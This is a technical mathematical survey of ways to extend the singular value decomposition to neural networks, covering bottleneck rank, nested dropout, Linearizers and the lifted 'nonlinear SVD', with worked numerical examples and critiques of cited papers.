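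For the lower bound, take an input x where the Jacobian has its largest rank. J(x) is a product of the weight matrices with gates in between, and the gates can only reduce the matrices' sum of squared entries. The network's sum of squared weights is therefore at least the minimum that a linear network of the same depth L needs to represent J(x). That minimum divided by L tends to the rank of J(x) as L grows.

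Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank. For the clipping map on the ring, the theorem shows that the limit is between 1 and 2, and the conjecture implies that it is 2. Jacot proved that the limit has properties 2 to 4 above, but not that it is always a whole number.

The next term depends on the sizes of the singular values. For a matrix of rank k, R_L(A) is approximately kL + 2 ln(σ_1σ_2⋯σ_k). For diag(1, 0.01) and 100 layers, this gives 190.8, and the exact value is 191.2. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) shows that the corresponding term for a nonlinear map is at least 2 ln of the product of the nonzero singular values of J(x), at every x where the rank of J(x) equals the limit, so this term penalises steep functions.

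According to the same paper, if the squared weights add up to at most kL plus a constant, and J(x) has rank k at some input, then most weight matrices in a very deep network have k singular values close to 1 and the rest close to 0. The SVD of a middle layer then reveals the number of dimensions in use but gives almost no information about the gains of f. In an earlier experiment, Jacot trained a 13-layer network on 500 examples of a function with 50 inputs, 50 outputs and rank 4. The data had approximately four dimensions in the middle layers, but the sum of the squared weights averaged about 6 per layer because the outer layers still raised the average at this depth.

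### Approximating a map through k dimensions

For a matrix, the rank also gives a way to truncate, because A_k is the best rank-k approximation. To look for a nonlinear version, let e_k(f) be the smallest worst-case error over the unit ball when we replace f with h∘g, where g is a continuous map from the input to k numbers and h is a continuous map from those numbers to the output space. Restricting g and h to piecewise linear maps doesn't change e_k(f), because piecewise linear maps can approximate any continuous map arbitrarily closely on a bounded set.

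For a matrix, the extra freedom doesn't help, and e_k(A) = σ_(k+1). By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a continuous map from the unit sphere in k + 1 dimensions to k numbers takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. So g takes the same value at x and −x for some unit vector x in the span of v_1, …, v_(k+1). The approximation then gives the same output at both points, but the correct outputs, Ax and −Ax, are at least 2σ_(k+1) apart, so one of the two errors is at least σ_(k+1). Truncating the SVD to k terms achieves this bound.

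For a ReLU layer without bias, f(x) and f(−x) differ by Ax, so the same argument gives e_k(f) ≥ σ_(k+1)/2. The two-neuron layer reaches this bound for k = 1. The encoder maps x to the number u_1ᵀf(x). Outputs with the same value lie on a segment parallel to u_2 that runs from one of the coordinate axes to the curved edge of the image. The longest segment goes from the origin to f(v_2) and has length 0.618. Decoding each number to the midpoint of its segment gives an error of at most 0.309, half the error of the best layer with a rank-one weight matrix.

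On a finite training set, however, the best error is zero for every k ≥ 1. Let g be the projection onto a line on which all the training inputs land at different points, and let h join the corresponding outputs with straight segments, in the order in which the inputs fall on the line. Then h∘g has bottleneck rank 1 and fits every training example exactly, whatever function produced the data. Unlike singular values, the training errors therefore can't be used to determine how many dimensions f needs.

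Such a fit has to be steep. Suppose the inputs are a 100×100 grid of points in the unit square, spaced 0.01 apart, and the target is the identity. For a rank-one fit h∘g, consider the straight segment between the grid points where g is smallest and largest. Along this segment, g takes every value it has at the other grid points, so h∘g passes through all 10,000 outputs. The output path has length at least 99.99, while the segment has length at most 1.40, so the fit must stretch lengths somewhere by a factor of at least 71. For N random examples of a map with Jacobian rank k, Jacot shows that this factor grows at least like N^(1 − 1/k).

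This steepness makes weight decay favour the identity over a rank-one fit only up to a certain depth. In a network with L layers, the penalty per layer is at least 71^(2/L) for a rank-one fit to the grid and at most 2 for the identity, so the identity has the smaller penalty in networks with up to 12 layers. But the total penalty for a fixed rank-one fit is L plus a constant, so it is smaller than the identity's when L is large enough. Jacot never saw gradient descent settle on a fit whose rank was too low, even in very deep networks. His partial explanation is that a rank-one fit to many examples tends to lie in a very narrow minimum of the loss. The case of ranks between 1 and the true rank remains open.

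### Limiting the steepness of encoder and decoder

Cohen, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation*, limit how steep the encoder and decoder can be by requiring both to have Lipschitz constants of at most a fixed γ ≥ 1. Under this restriction, the n-th stable manifold width of a set K is the smallest achievable worst-case distance between a point of K and its reconstruction from n numbers. The older manifold widths require only continuity, so a tiny change in the code can still produce a large change in the output. The Lipschitz bounds limit the effect of noise in the input and rounding errors in the code.

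These bounds rule out exact rank-one fits to the grid. With γ = 2, the encoder sends the grid into an interval of length at most 2.8, and the decoder turns the interval into a curve of length at most 5.6. The points within a distance r of such a curve cover an area of at most 11.2r + πr², so a curve this short can't come close to every part of the square. Some grid point has an error of at least 0.07, even on finer grids.

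For a matrix A, the stable widths are the singular values. If K is the image of the unit ball under A, projecting onto u_1, …, u_n is an encoder with Lipschitz constant 1 and error σ_(n+1). The Borsuk–Ulam argument shows that no continuous method has a smaller error, so the n-th width is σ_(n+1) for every γ. For the two-neuron layer, the encoder and decoder described above have Lipschitz constants of 1 and about 1.9, so with γ = 2 the first stable width of the layer's image is still 0.309.

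Cohen and colleagues also relate the stable widths to entropy numbers. The n-th entropy number is the smallest radius at which 2ⁿ balls can cover K. With Euclidean lengths and γ = 2, the stable width for 26n numbers is at most three times the n-th entropy number. Conversely, if the stable widths fall like n^(−r) for some r > 0, the entropy numbers fall at least that fast. The older manifold widths don't satisfy this converse. We can therefore estimate how compressible a set is by counting balls, without finding an encoder. But as with the older widths, the encoders for different n need not be related.

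### Training the first k units to suffice

We can also try to obtain nested codes through training. An autoencoder is a network that encodes its input as K numbers, or units, and then reconstructs the input from them. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, draw a random number b at each training step and set all units after the b-th to zero. On average, the network minimises

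p(1)C_1 + p(2)C_2 + … + p(K)C_K,

where C_b is the reconstruction error using only the first b units, and p(b) > 0 is the probability of drawing b. Unit 1 is always present, while unit K is present only when b = K, so the most useful information should go into the early units.

If the encoder and decoder are linear, nested dropout recovers the SVD. Let Y be the matrix whose columns are the mean-centred data points. Without dropout, the best autoencoder with K units reconstructs Y_K, but any invertible mixing of the units does equally well. With nested dropout, the singular vectors minimise all of C_1, …, C_K at once, so any minimiser of the weighted sum must do so too. If the singular values are distinct, the first b units of any minimiser therefore reconstruct Y_b, and unit b contributes Y_b − Y_{b−1} = σ_bu_bv_bᵀ. Rippel and colleagues prove that if the decoder's columns are orthonormal,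 the solution is unique and consists of the principal components of the data in decreasing order. The probabilities p(b) don't affect the result as long as none is zero.

*Operator SVD with Neural Networks via Nested Low-Rank Approximation* (Ryu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same argument to linear operators that act on functions. Neural networks represent the singular functions, and training minimizes a weighted sum of the errors at every rank up to a chosen limit. For compact operators with distinct leading singular values, every global minimum gives the singular functions in the right order. In one test, the method found 16 energy states of a two-dimensional hydrogen atom far more accurately than two earlier neural methods. A solution that is optimal at every rank exists because the operator is linear, even though the networks are nonlinear.

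A nonlinear decoder has no such guarantee. If no single network minimises every C_b at once, the result is a compromise that depends on the probabilities p(b). The effect of unit b can also depend on the units before it, so the reconstruction from b units is no longer a sum of b terms, and the reconstructions are not nested in the SVD's sense even though the codes are. A flexible enough network could even reconstruct the whole training set from unit 1 alone, using a rank-one fit, making the other units unnecessary.

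The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Rippel and colleagues searched a million items in about 200 microseconds per query, using ordered codes of length 2,048 and comparing only as many leading units as necessary. *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows* (2020) extends the method to invertible networks. Fast search and adjustable compression show that the order is useful, but not that the first k units are the best possible set of k units.

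Nested dropout can be slow even in the linear case. Late units are rarely present, so they receive small updates, as *σ-PCA* (2023) points out. To avoid this, Rippel and colleagues freeze each unit once it has converged, then move on to the next. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) removes the randomness by minimising the weighted sum directly. But the condition number of that problem still grows at least quadratically with the number of units, which slows gradient descent.

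A recent version orders the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret language models. These autoencoders have more units than the input has dimensions, but only a few units are active for each input. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that nested dropout recovers the true features exactly, ordered by how often they occur, if the sparse codes are unique and non-negative.

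The theorem can't hold in this generality, because the loss depends on the size of a feature as well as its frequency. Suppose 60% of inputs equal (1, 0) and 40% equal (0, 2), and only one unit may be active at a time. When only the first unit is available, the average squared error is 1.6 if the more frequent feature comes first and 0.6 if the other does. The loss is therefore lowest with the less frequent feature first.

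In Wang and colleagues' synthetic test, all features had coefficients of similar size, so this conflict didn't arise. The learned order had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the true order, compared with 0.12 for the best alternative. On the language model Gemma-2 2B, ordered autoencoders trained from different random starts agreed more on feature order than the alternatives did. They agreed less on the features themselves across all 4,096, although the earliest features were more consistent.

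### Residual networks and learning one dimension at a time

The proof of the depth theorem relies on how large a layer's weights must be to pass k numbers through unchanged. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, so a block with all weights set to zero already does this. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, proves that a preference for low rank can remain because of the matrices that embed the input and read out the result.

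The balance depends on λ, the weight of the penalty on the residual blocks relative to the penalty on these two outer matrices. For linear networks of infinite depth whose blocks each contain two matrices, a singular value σ adds σ to the minimum total penalty if σ ≤ λ, and λ(1 + ln(σ/λ)) otherwise. When λ is large, the total is the nuclear norm. When λ is small, the penalty is smallest when the outer matrices are small and the blocks amplify each direction. Each direction then adds λ ln(1/λ) to leading order, whatever the value of σ.

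The total divided by λ ln(1/λ) therefore tends slowly to the rank as λ goes to zero. For the 2×2 matrix A with singular values 1.618 and 0.618, the ratio is 2.43 at λ = 0.01 and still 2.14 at λ = 0.000001. For residual networks with ReLUs, Boix-Adsera proves that if the depth goes to infinity first and λ then goes to zero, the limiting values of the same ratio lie between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank. The theorem doesn't determine where in that range they fall, and it applies only to small λ.

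These results concern the weights with the smallest norm, which training may not find. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study the path that gradient descent takes from very small initial weights. The path starts near a saddle point, where all weights are zero and the gradient vanishes, and stays there until it escapes in a direction that lowers the loss. They prove that in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, the deeper layers have weight matrices of approximately rank one. For large enough ℓ, the squares of all singular values after the first in layer ℓ make up at most a constant times 1/√ℓ of the total sum of squares.

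The first layers can have a higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues compare ways for a three-layer network to leave the saddle when the data are eight points spaced evenly around a circle, with targets that alternate between two values. The fastest direction with all matrices of rank one has a speed of 0.414, but a direction with a rank-two first layer has a speed of 0.5. Wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction.

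Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that after this first escape, training moves from one saddle to the next with the bottleneck rank gradually rising, and stops at the smallest rank that fits the data. Linear networks behave this way with the ordinary rank. When they trained a six-layer ReLU network on MNIST, one singular value dominated each layer after the first drop in the loss, and a second emerged towards the end of training. They have not proved that gradient descent finds the fastest escape direction, or that the deeper layers stay close to rank one until the next saddle. Even if the conjecture is true, it would guarantee only that the fits increase in rank, not that each one is the previous fit plus a new term.

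## Making a network linear by changing coordinates

As mentioned above, a map that becomes linear after an invertible change of coordinates on each side can use the SVD of the resulting matrix. Berman, Hallak and Shocher, in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, design networks to have this property. Their networks, called Linearizers, have the form

f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x)),

where A is a matrix and g_x and g_y are invertible neural networks. Training adjusts all three together.

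An invertible network usually consists of blocks that split their input into two parts, p and q. A block keeps q and replaces p with p·s(q) + t(q), entry by entry, with s(q) positive. The functions s and t can be arbitrary networks. To undo the block, we recompute s(q) and t(q), then subtract t(q) and divide by s(q).

### A new addition and an exact SVD

Any invertible map g gives us a new way to add vectors, scale them by a number c and take inner products:

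- u ⊕ v = g⁻¹(g(u) + g(v))
- c ⊙ u = g⁻¹(c·g(u))
- ⟨u, v⟩ = g(u)ᵀg(v)

If we use g_x for inputs and g_y for outputs, f is linear. Since g_y(f(x)) = A g_x(x),

f(x ⊕ x′) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x) + A g_x(x′)) = f(x) ⊕ f(x′),

and scaling works the same way. The map also has an adjoint that doesn't depend on the input, g_x⁻¹(Aᵀg_y(y)).

Now let A have the SVD UΣVᵀ. The input singular vectors of f are ṽ_i = g_x⁻¹(v_i) and its output singular vectors are ũ_i = g_y⁻¹(u_i). Both sets are orthonormal in the new inner products, and f(ṽ_i) = g_y⁻¹(σ_iu_i) = σ_i ⊙ ũ_i. Under the new addition and scalar multiplication, f(x) is the sum of the ũ_i with coefficients σ_i v_iᵀg_x(x).

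A simple example is the layer φ(Ax), where φ is the leaky ReLU that multiplies negative entries by 0.1. Since φ is invertible, this layer is a Linearizer for any matrix A, with g_x(x) = x and g_y = φ⁻¹. Take A with rows (0, 1) and (1, −1) again. For the input (1, 0), the two terms of its SVD are (−0.447, 0.724) and (0.447, 0.276), which φ turns into (−0.045, 0.724) and (0.447, 0.276). Their ordinary sum is (0.402, 1), but the layer's output is (0, 1). The new addition first divides the negative entry by 0.1, which restores −0.447, so the first entries cancel and the result is (0, 1). An ordinary ReLU would have turned −0.447 into 0, and the original value could not be recovered from that.

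### Truncation is optimal in the new distance

We can truncate a Linearizer by truncating its matrix:

f_k(x) = g_y⁻¹(A_k g_x(x)).

These approximations are nested, because f_(k+1) is f_k plus one more term under ⊕. They are optimal if we measure the size of an input by ‖g_x(x)‖ and the distance between two outputs by ‖g_y(y) − g_y(y′)‖. In this distance, replacing A with a matrix L causes an error of ‖(A − L)g_x(x)‖ at x, so the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem applies. The worst-case error of f_k over inputs of size at most one is σ_(k+1). No continuous map that passes through k numbers has a smaller worst-case error, by the Borsuk–Ulam argument we used for matrices.

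In the ordinary distance, f_k need not be optimal. For A = diag(1.1, 1) in a leaky layer, as with the ordinary ReLU, truncating A gives a worst-case error of 1, and the averaging matrix ½[[1.1, 1], [1.1, 1]] does better, with 0.787. The new distance counts errors in negative outputs at ten times their ordinary size. In this distance, the errors are those of the matrices alone, so truncation does better, with 1 against 1.05 for averaging.

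### The map determines only the rank

The singular values of a Linearizer depend on the chosen coordinates, and the same map f can be written in many coordinates. Berman and colleagues show that when g_x and g_y are free, they can absorb everything in A except its rank. Replacing g_x with Vᵀg_x and g_y with Uᵀg_y leaves Σ as the matrix in the middle. Multiplying the i-th entry of the new g_x by σ_i wherever σ_i is positive then reduces Σ to a matrix of zeros and ones. Neither step changes f.

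For the leaky two-neuron layer, we could choose g_x(x) = Ax and use the identity as the middle matrix. The singular values are then 1 and 1 instead of 1.618 and 0.618. One best rank-one truncation of the identity keeps the first coordinate and gives the map φ(x_2, 0), which differs from φ(A_1x). Any invertible network f is also a Linearizer, with g_x = f, the identity as its matrix, and g_y(y) = y. All its singular values are then 1, however strongly f stretches its inputs.

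Changing coordinates does preserve the rank. If A has rank r, the outputs of f form a continuous deformation of an r-dimensional space, and no continuous invertible map can change that dimension.

The same thing happens with matrices. If we write A = PΣQ and let P and Q be any invertible matrices, we can reduce Σ to zeros and ones. The SVD has unique singular values because U and V must be orthogonal, so they can't stretch anything.

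We could similarly restrict g_x and g_y by requiring them to preserve lengths. Then ‖f(x)‖ = ‖A g_x(x)‖, and σ_1 is the largest ordinary gain of f. The gains of f also determine the other singular values, because for any c that isn't a singular value, the topology of the set of unit inputs with gain below c determines how many singular values lie below c.

But this restriction excludes even the leaky two-neuron layer. Its gain has two local maxima on the unit circle, 1.416 and 1.005, whereas the two maxima of a matrix, at v_1 and −v_1, are equal. Brown and colleagues still require their map v to preserve lengths, but let it map into a larger space. In one experiment, Berman and colleagues only encourage g to preserve lengths, using a small penalty during training.

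### Using the same coordinates for inputs and outputs

When inputs and outputs are of the same kind, such as images, we can set g_x = g_y = g. Then f = g⁻¹Ag, and applying f repeatedly corresponds to taking powers of A. For example, f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x exactly when A² = A.

The network g can no longer absorb the singular values, because any change to g also changes g⁻¹. Replacing g with S⁻¹g, where S is an invertible matrix, changes A to S⁻¹AS, which has the same eigenvalues. If g and its inverse are differentiable, f determines these eigenvalues. This is because the point p = g⁻¹(0) is a fixed point of f, and the Jacobian of f there is G⁻¹AG, where G is the Jacobian of g at p.

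The singular values are still not determined. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) and the one with rows (2, 3) and (0, 0.5) both have eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, so a suitable S turns one into the other. The first has singular values 2 and 0.5, and the second has 3.63 and 0.28.

If g only has to be continuous with a continuous inverse, even the eigenvalues can change. For example, the Linearizer with g(t) = t³ and A = 8 on the real line is f(t) = (8t³)^(1/3) = 2t, which is also the Linearizer with g(t) = t and A = 2. Nicolaas Kuiper and Joel Robbin worked out what is preserved for real matrices with no eigenvalues that are roots of unity. Budnitska (2010) restates their theorem in *Topological classification of affine operators on unitary and Euclidean spaces*. For the nonzero eigenvalues inside the unit circle, only their number and the sign of their product are preserved, and the same is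 true of those outside it. Eigenvalues that are zero or lie on the circle keep more of their structure.

Berman and colleagues reply that A matters in practice because their applications combine one pair of networks with many matrices, such as one for each time step or painting style. A change of coordinates that simplifies one matrix also changes the others, so in general the networks can't absorb them all.

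### Why a ReLU layer is not a Linearizer

The inputs that f maps to a given output y are those with A g_x(x) = g_y(y). The solutions z of Az = g_y(y) form a shifted copy of the null space of A, which has dimension n − r if the Linearizer has n inputs and A has rank r. The map g_x⁻¹ bends this copy without tearing it or gluing parts together, so every set of inputs that share an output also has dimension n − r.

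A ReLU on the line violates this. It sends the whole half-line t ≤ 0, a one-dimensional set, to 0, but only one input to 1. A Linearizer on the line is either constant or one-to-one. The two-neuron layer also violates it, because its sets of equal output include single points, half-lines and a whole sector.

The problem affects most ReLU layers. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that any layer with n inputs and fewer than 2n neurons maps some pair of different inputs to the same output. If the layer's weight matrix has rank n, some input also activates n neurons with linearly independent weights, and no other input gives the same output. Such a layer therefore has some outputs that come from exactly one input and others that come from more than one, so it can't be a Linearizer.

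With 2n neurons, it becomes possible for a layer to send different inputs to different outputs. The layer that maps x to (max(0, x), max(0, −x)) does this, because subtracting the second half of the output from the first recovers x. When n = 1, the outputs form two half-lines that meet at a corner. The invertible map g_y(p) = (p_1 − p_2, min(p_1, p_2)) straightens them into the horizontal axis, so this layer is a Linearizer if g_y is allowed to have corners. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026) finds that a large layer with random Gaussian weights needs about 6.7n neurons to keep all inputs distinct.

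A leaky ReLU avoids the problem at any positive slope, and *Normalizing Flows* (2019), a review of invertible networks, lists it as a possible replacement for ReLU. But the new coordinates become more distorted as the slope approaches zero. Two outputs that differ by 0.01 in a negative coordinate are 0.1 apart in the new distance at slope 0.1, and 10 apart at slope 0.001. The singular values for g_x(x) = x stay at 1.618 and 0.618 at every positive slope, so you can't tell from them that the limiting ReLU layer isn't a Linearizer.

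Stacking leaky layers can also break the form. Two Linearizers combine into g_z⁻¹(A_2A_1g_x(x)) if the first one's output coordinates are the second one's input coordinates, but ordinary leaky layers don't match like this. With one input and two hidden neurons, a leaky network can compute φ(t) + φ(−t) = 0.9|t|. Two values of t give 0.9 but only one gives 0, so this network isn't a Linearizer. *LU-Net* (2023) keeps every layer the same width, writes each weight matrix as a product of two triangular matrices, and uses a smooth leaky activation. The whole network is then invertible, so we can again set all its singular values to 1.

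### Fitting any finite training set

Berman and colleagues acknowledge that the form restricts which functions a Linearizer can compute. For example, it can't send exactly three points to zero, because the set of inputs it sends to zero is empty, a single point or infinite.

The restriction also affects simple classification problems. For example, a Linearizer with two inputs and one output can't give values above a threshold on a disc and below it on a ring around the disc. If its output isn't constant, the inputs with values above the threshold form a deformed half-plane. This set is connected and extends to infinity, so if it contains the disc, it must cross the ring. Invertible networks face a similar restriction. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) explains that continuous invertible maps can't change how sets are linked, and that adding dimensions removes this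 obstacle.

A Linearizer can still fit any finite sample from the disc and the ring. Berman and colleagues prove that for any finite training set with at least two input dimensions, a Linearizer can make the error on every example as small as we like. The proof chooses g_x to move the i-th input to the point (i, 0, …, 0) and g_y to move the i-th target to the corresponding point in the output space. The linear map A then only has to keep the first coordinate. If some targets are equal, we can first shift them slightly apart, because the theorem allows a small error. Berman and colleagues add that realistic data often lies near a low-dimensional surface, so the infinite sets that the form requires can lie off that surface.

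Only the first coordinate matters in this construction, so a rank-one matrix is enough to fit any training set. Fitting the data therefore doesn't determine even the matrix's rank, as we saw with bottleneck rank. The theorem also doesn't turn an existing ReLU network into a Linearizer that agrees with it on new inputs.

In experiments, the restriction did little harm to performance. A Linearizer predicted attributes of faces in CelebA photos with 87.6% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network. On weather forecasting, its squared error was 5% to 10% higher than that of PatchTST, a specialised model.

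### One-step image generation

The main application is generating images by flow matching, where a network learns the velocity that carries random noise towards an image. Generating an image normally means following this velocity in many small steps, each requiring a run of the network. Berman and colleagues use a Linearizer with g_x = g_y = g and a different matrix A_t for each time t. In the coordinates z = g(x), a step of length Δt multiplies z by I + Δt·A_t. The product of these matrices is a single matrix B, which can be computed in advance. Generating an image from noise x_0 then takes one pass, g⁻¹(B g(x_0)).

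The usual score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The table also includes results on 64×64-pixel CelebA images from a follow-up paper, *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues, 2026).

| Steps | Linearizer | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 405 | 325 |
| 10 | 152 | 120.9 |
| 100 | 127 | 110.4 |
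| 100, collapsed into one | 131 | 124.5 |
| 1,000, collapsed into one | 123 | 113.2 |

In exact arithmetic, 100 steps and their collapsed version give the same image, so the gap between 127 and 131 must come from numerical differences or from the sample of images. A summary of *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?* for general readers describes the one-step generator as having "no quality loss". That is roughly true compared with running the same model for 100 steps, but Berman and colleagues say that their FID isn't yet competitive with the best image generators. They also note that invertible networks are harder to train than ordinary ones, and that exactly which functions a Linearizer can represent is still an open question. The experiment uses the fact that linear maps can be multiplied together, but doesn't test whether truncating A gives good approximations.

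Ehrlich and colleagues allow g to reduce the number of dimensions. Their blocks compute p·s(q) + t(q) as before but discard q. This g has no inverse, but it has a right inverse g†, meaning that g(g†(y)) = y for every y. The proof of linearity and the collapse into one step need only this property. The matrices now act on 128 numbers instead of 12,288, and the network that produces them has 1.7 million parameters instead of 101.5 million. But the new distance between two different images can be zero, because g may map both to the same point. The new addition and inner product therefore work only on the 128-dimensional surface of images that g† produces.

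Discarding dimensions in this way doesn't extend the method to ReLU layers, because the Jacobian of g must have full rank everywhere. All sets of inputs on which g is constant therefore still have the same dimension. Ehrlich and colleagues note that real classifiers whose outputs saturate don't meet the full-rank condition, and that in those cases their guarantees apply only to the network trained to imitate the classifier.

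## A nonlinear SVD by lifting to a larger space

*Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?* uses invertible coordinates to give a Linearizer an exact SVD, but these coordinates can't represent a ReLU layer that sends a whole region of inputs to one output. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each input more coordinates than it has entries, so that inputs with the same output can still map to different points. In 2024, Brown and several co-authors proved that, with these extra coordinates, a very large class of functions can be factorised in the form of an SVD. In May 2026, Brown and colleagues showed that most neural networks belong to this class. They call the factorisation the nonlinear SVD (NLSVD).

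Suppose f has n inputs and m outputs, f(0) = 0, and the gain of f never exceeds some finite number. The theorem states that

f(x) = UΣv(x).

Here U is an orthogonal m×m matrix, and Σ is an m×(m + n) matrix with non-negative numbers σ_1, …, σ_m on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The map v, called the lift, replaces Vᵀ. It maps each input to a vector with m + n entries, preserves length (‖v(x)‖ = ‖x‖), and is injective, so it never sends two different inputs to the same point. Both conditions on f are necessary, because v sends 0 to 0 and Σ can't stretch v(x) by more than a factor of its largest diagonal entry.

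### The proof, worked for a ReLU on the plane

The proof takes U = I and builds v directly:

1. For each output f_i, let α_i be the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of |f_i(x)|/‖x‖.
2. Choose positive numbers σ_i large enough that α_1²/σ_1² + … + α_m²/σ_m² < 1.
3. Put f_i(x)/σ_i in the i-th entry of v(x), for i = 1, …, m. By step 2, the squares of these entries add up to less than ‖x‖² for every nonzero x.
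4. Put a(x)x in the last n entries, where a(x) is the positive number that makes up the missing length: a(x)² = 1 − [f_1(x)²/σ_1² + … + f_m(x)²/σ_m²]/‖x‖².

Multiplying by Σ reverses the division by σ_i and drops the copy of x, which leaves f(x). We chose a(x) so that the lift preserves length. The lift is also injective. If v(x) = v(y), then x and y have the same length, and they point in the same direction because a(x)x = a(y)y and both a(x) and a(y) are positive, so x = y.

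For f(x) = max(0, x) on the plane, α_1 = α_2 = 1, and σ_1 = σ_2 = 2 satisfies step 2. The input (0.6, −0.8) has the output (0.6, 0), so a(x)² = 1 − 0.09 and

v(0.6, −0.8) = (0.3, 0, 0.572, −0.763).

This vector has length one, and Σ turns it back into (0.6, 0). The input (−0.6, −0.8) has output zero and lifts to (0, 0, −0.6, −0.8).

A lift into the plane wouldn't be enough for this layer. The layer sends every unit input with two negative entries to zero, so Σ would have to send the lifts of all these inputs to zero, and those lifts would be different points on the unit circle. There are infinitely many such inputs, but a nonzero 2×2 matrix sends at most two points of the circle to zero.

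Computing v(x) requires computing f(x) first, so the construction doesn't break f into simpler parts. In the SVD of a matrix, Vᵀ only rotates or reflects the input. Here v contains all of f, and Σ only rescales and deletes entries.

### Many different values fit the same function

For the ReLU on the plane, step 2 requires 1/σ_1² + 1/σ_2² < 1. The pairs (2, 2), (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 1.01) all satisfy this, so f doesn't determine σ_1 and σ_2.

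Step 2 is also stricter than necessary, because it adds up the largest gains of the outputs even when no single input attains them all. The proof needs only the consequence in step 3. If every σ_i is the same number S, the squares in step 3 add up to ‖f(x)‖²/S², so any S above the largest gain of f will do. Every function the theorem covers therefore has an NLSVD in which all the values are equal, and these values give only an upper bound on the gain of f.

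The same is true of matrices. The matrix A with singular values 1.618 and 0.618 has an NLSVD whose two values are both 1.7. Its ordinary SVD is also an NLSVD, with v(x) equal to Vᵀx followed by m zeros, but the theorem doesn't distinguish it from the others.

We could try to make the values unique by choosing the smallest ones that work. As we saw with the two-neuron layer, the values must be the semi-axes of an ellipse that contains the image of the unit circle. The ellipse of least area centred on the origin is unique, and for an invertible 2×2 matrix its semi-axes are the ordinary singular values. For some nonlinear maps, we have to enlarge this ellipse slightly to keep the lift injective. For the two-neuron layer, the semi-axes are 1.414 and 1, but the second value is no longer the error of the best rank-one approximation, which is 0.618 if we approximate the weight matrix.

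Brown and colleagues instead suggest setting each σ_i slightly above √m·α_i. The largest σ_i is then an upper bound on the gain of f, but it can be too high by a factor of about √m. For the ReLU on the plane, this gives two values just above 1.414, although the largest gain is 1. For a classifier with ten outputs, the bound can be too high by a factor of about 3.16. No factor smaller than √m works for every function. For example, if f(x) = (‖x‖, ‖x‖), both outputs have their largest gain, 1, at every nonzero input, so f has gain √2.

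### Lengths without angles

The matrix Vᵀ preserves both lengths and angles, but v in general preserves only lengths. If v also preserved angles, it would preserve inner products and would have to be linear, because ‖v(x + y) − v(x) − v(y)‖² expands into inner products and so would equal ‖(x + y) − x − y‖² = 0. The same argument works for multiples of x. If v is linear, so is f = UΣv, so a nonlinear f can't have a lift that preserves angles.

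Preserving all distances between inputs is impossible for the same reason, since 2xᵀy = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − ‖x − y‖². The lift is guaranteed to preserve only distances from the origin, although Brown and colleagues write that distances after the lift "calibrate directly to distances in input space". For example, a network with two ReLU neurons can compute f(t) = |t|. With σ_1 = 1.01, the lift sends 1 to (0.990, 0.140) and −1 to (0.990, −0.140). The inputs are 2 apart, but their lifts are only 0.28 apart, and a σ_1 closer to 1 would bring the lifts closer together.

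The construction doesn't return a linear lift even when f is linear. For f(x) = x_1 on the plane and σ_1 = 2, it sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.866, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 0, 1). A linear lift would then send their sum, (1, 1), to (0.5, 0.866, 1), but the construction sends it to (0.5, 0.935, 0.935).

A linear lift does exist for every matrix. Paul Halmos proved a theorem, which *Matrix convexity and unitary power dilations of Toeplitz-contractive operator tuples* (2024) traces to his foundational work of 1950, that any linear map T with ‖T‖ ≤ 1 is one block of a larger map that preserves inner products. *Noncommutative analysis, Multivariable spectral theory for operators in Hilbert space* (2014) gives the larger map explicitly. For a real matrix T, its first column of blocks is the lift

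x ↦ (Tx, (I − TᵀT)^½ x),

which preserves length because ‖Tx‖² + xᵀ(I − TᵀT)x = ‖x‖². Dividing a matrix by any σ at least as large as its norm gives a suitable T. For f(x) = x_1 and σ = 2, the lift is (x_1/2, 0.866x_1, x_2).

Brown and colleagues replace the matrix (I − TᵀT)^½ with the number a(x). This makes the construction work for nonlinear f, but the lift is then nonlinear even when f is linear. Even the linear lift gives σ = 2 instead of the singular value 1, so a lift being linear isn't enough to recover the singular values.

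### Truncation removes output directions

Let Σ_k be Σ with all diagonal entries after the k-th set to zero. In the construction above, U = I, so UΣ_kv(x) keeps the outputs f_1, …, f_k and replaces the rest with zeros. For a classifier with ten classes, truncating to rank nine sets the score of one class to zero.

Our choice of values determines which output is deleted first. For the ReLU on the plane, choosing (10, 1.01) deletes the second output, and choosing (1.01, 10) deletes the first. Either way, the worst-case error on unit inputs is 1, while a ReLU layer that uses the averaging matrix has a worst-case error of only 0.707.

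A different U doesn't solve the problem. Since Σ_k consists of the first k rows of Σ followed by zeros, UΣ_kv(x) is the orthogonal projection of f(x) onto the span of the first k columns of U, whatever the lift. The truncation error therefore can't be smaller than the largest distance from the outputs to the best k-dimensional subspace, which is the Kolmogorov number from the earlier table. For the two-neuron layer and k = 1, this bound is 0.816, while truncating the layer's weight matrix gives an error of 0.618 and a nonlinear encoder and decoder give 0.309. For a matrix, projecting the outputs onto the best k-dimensional subspace gives the smallest possible error.

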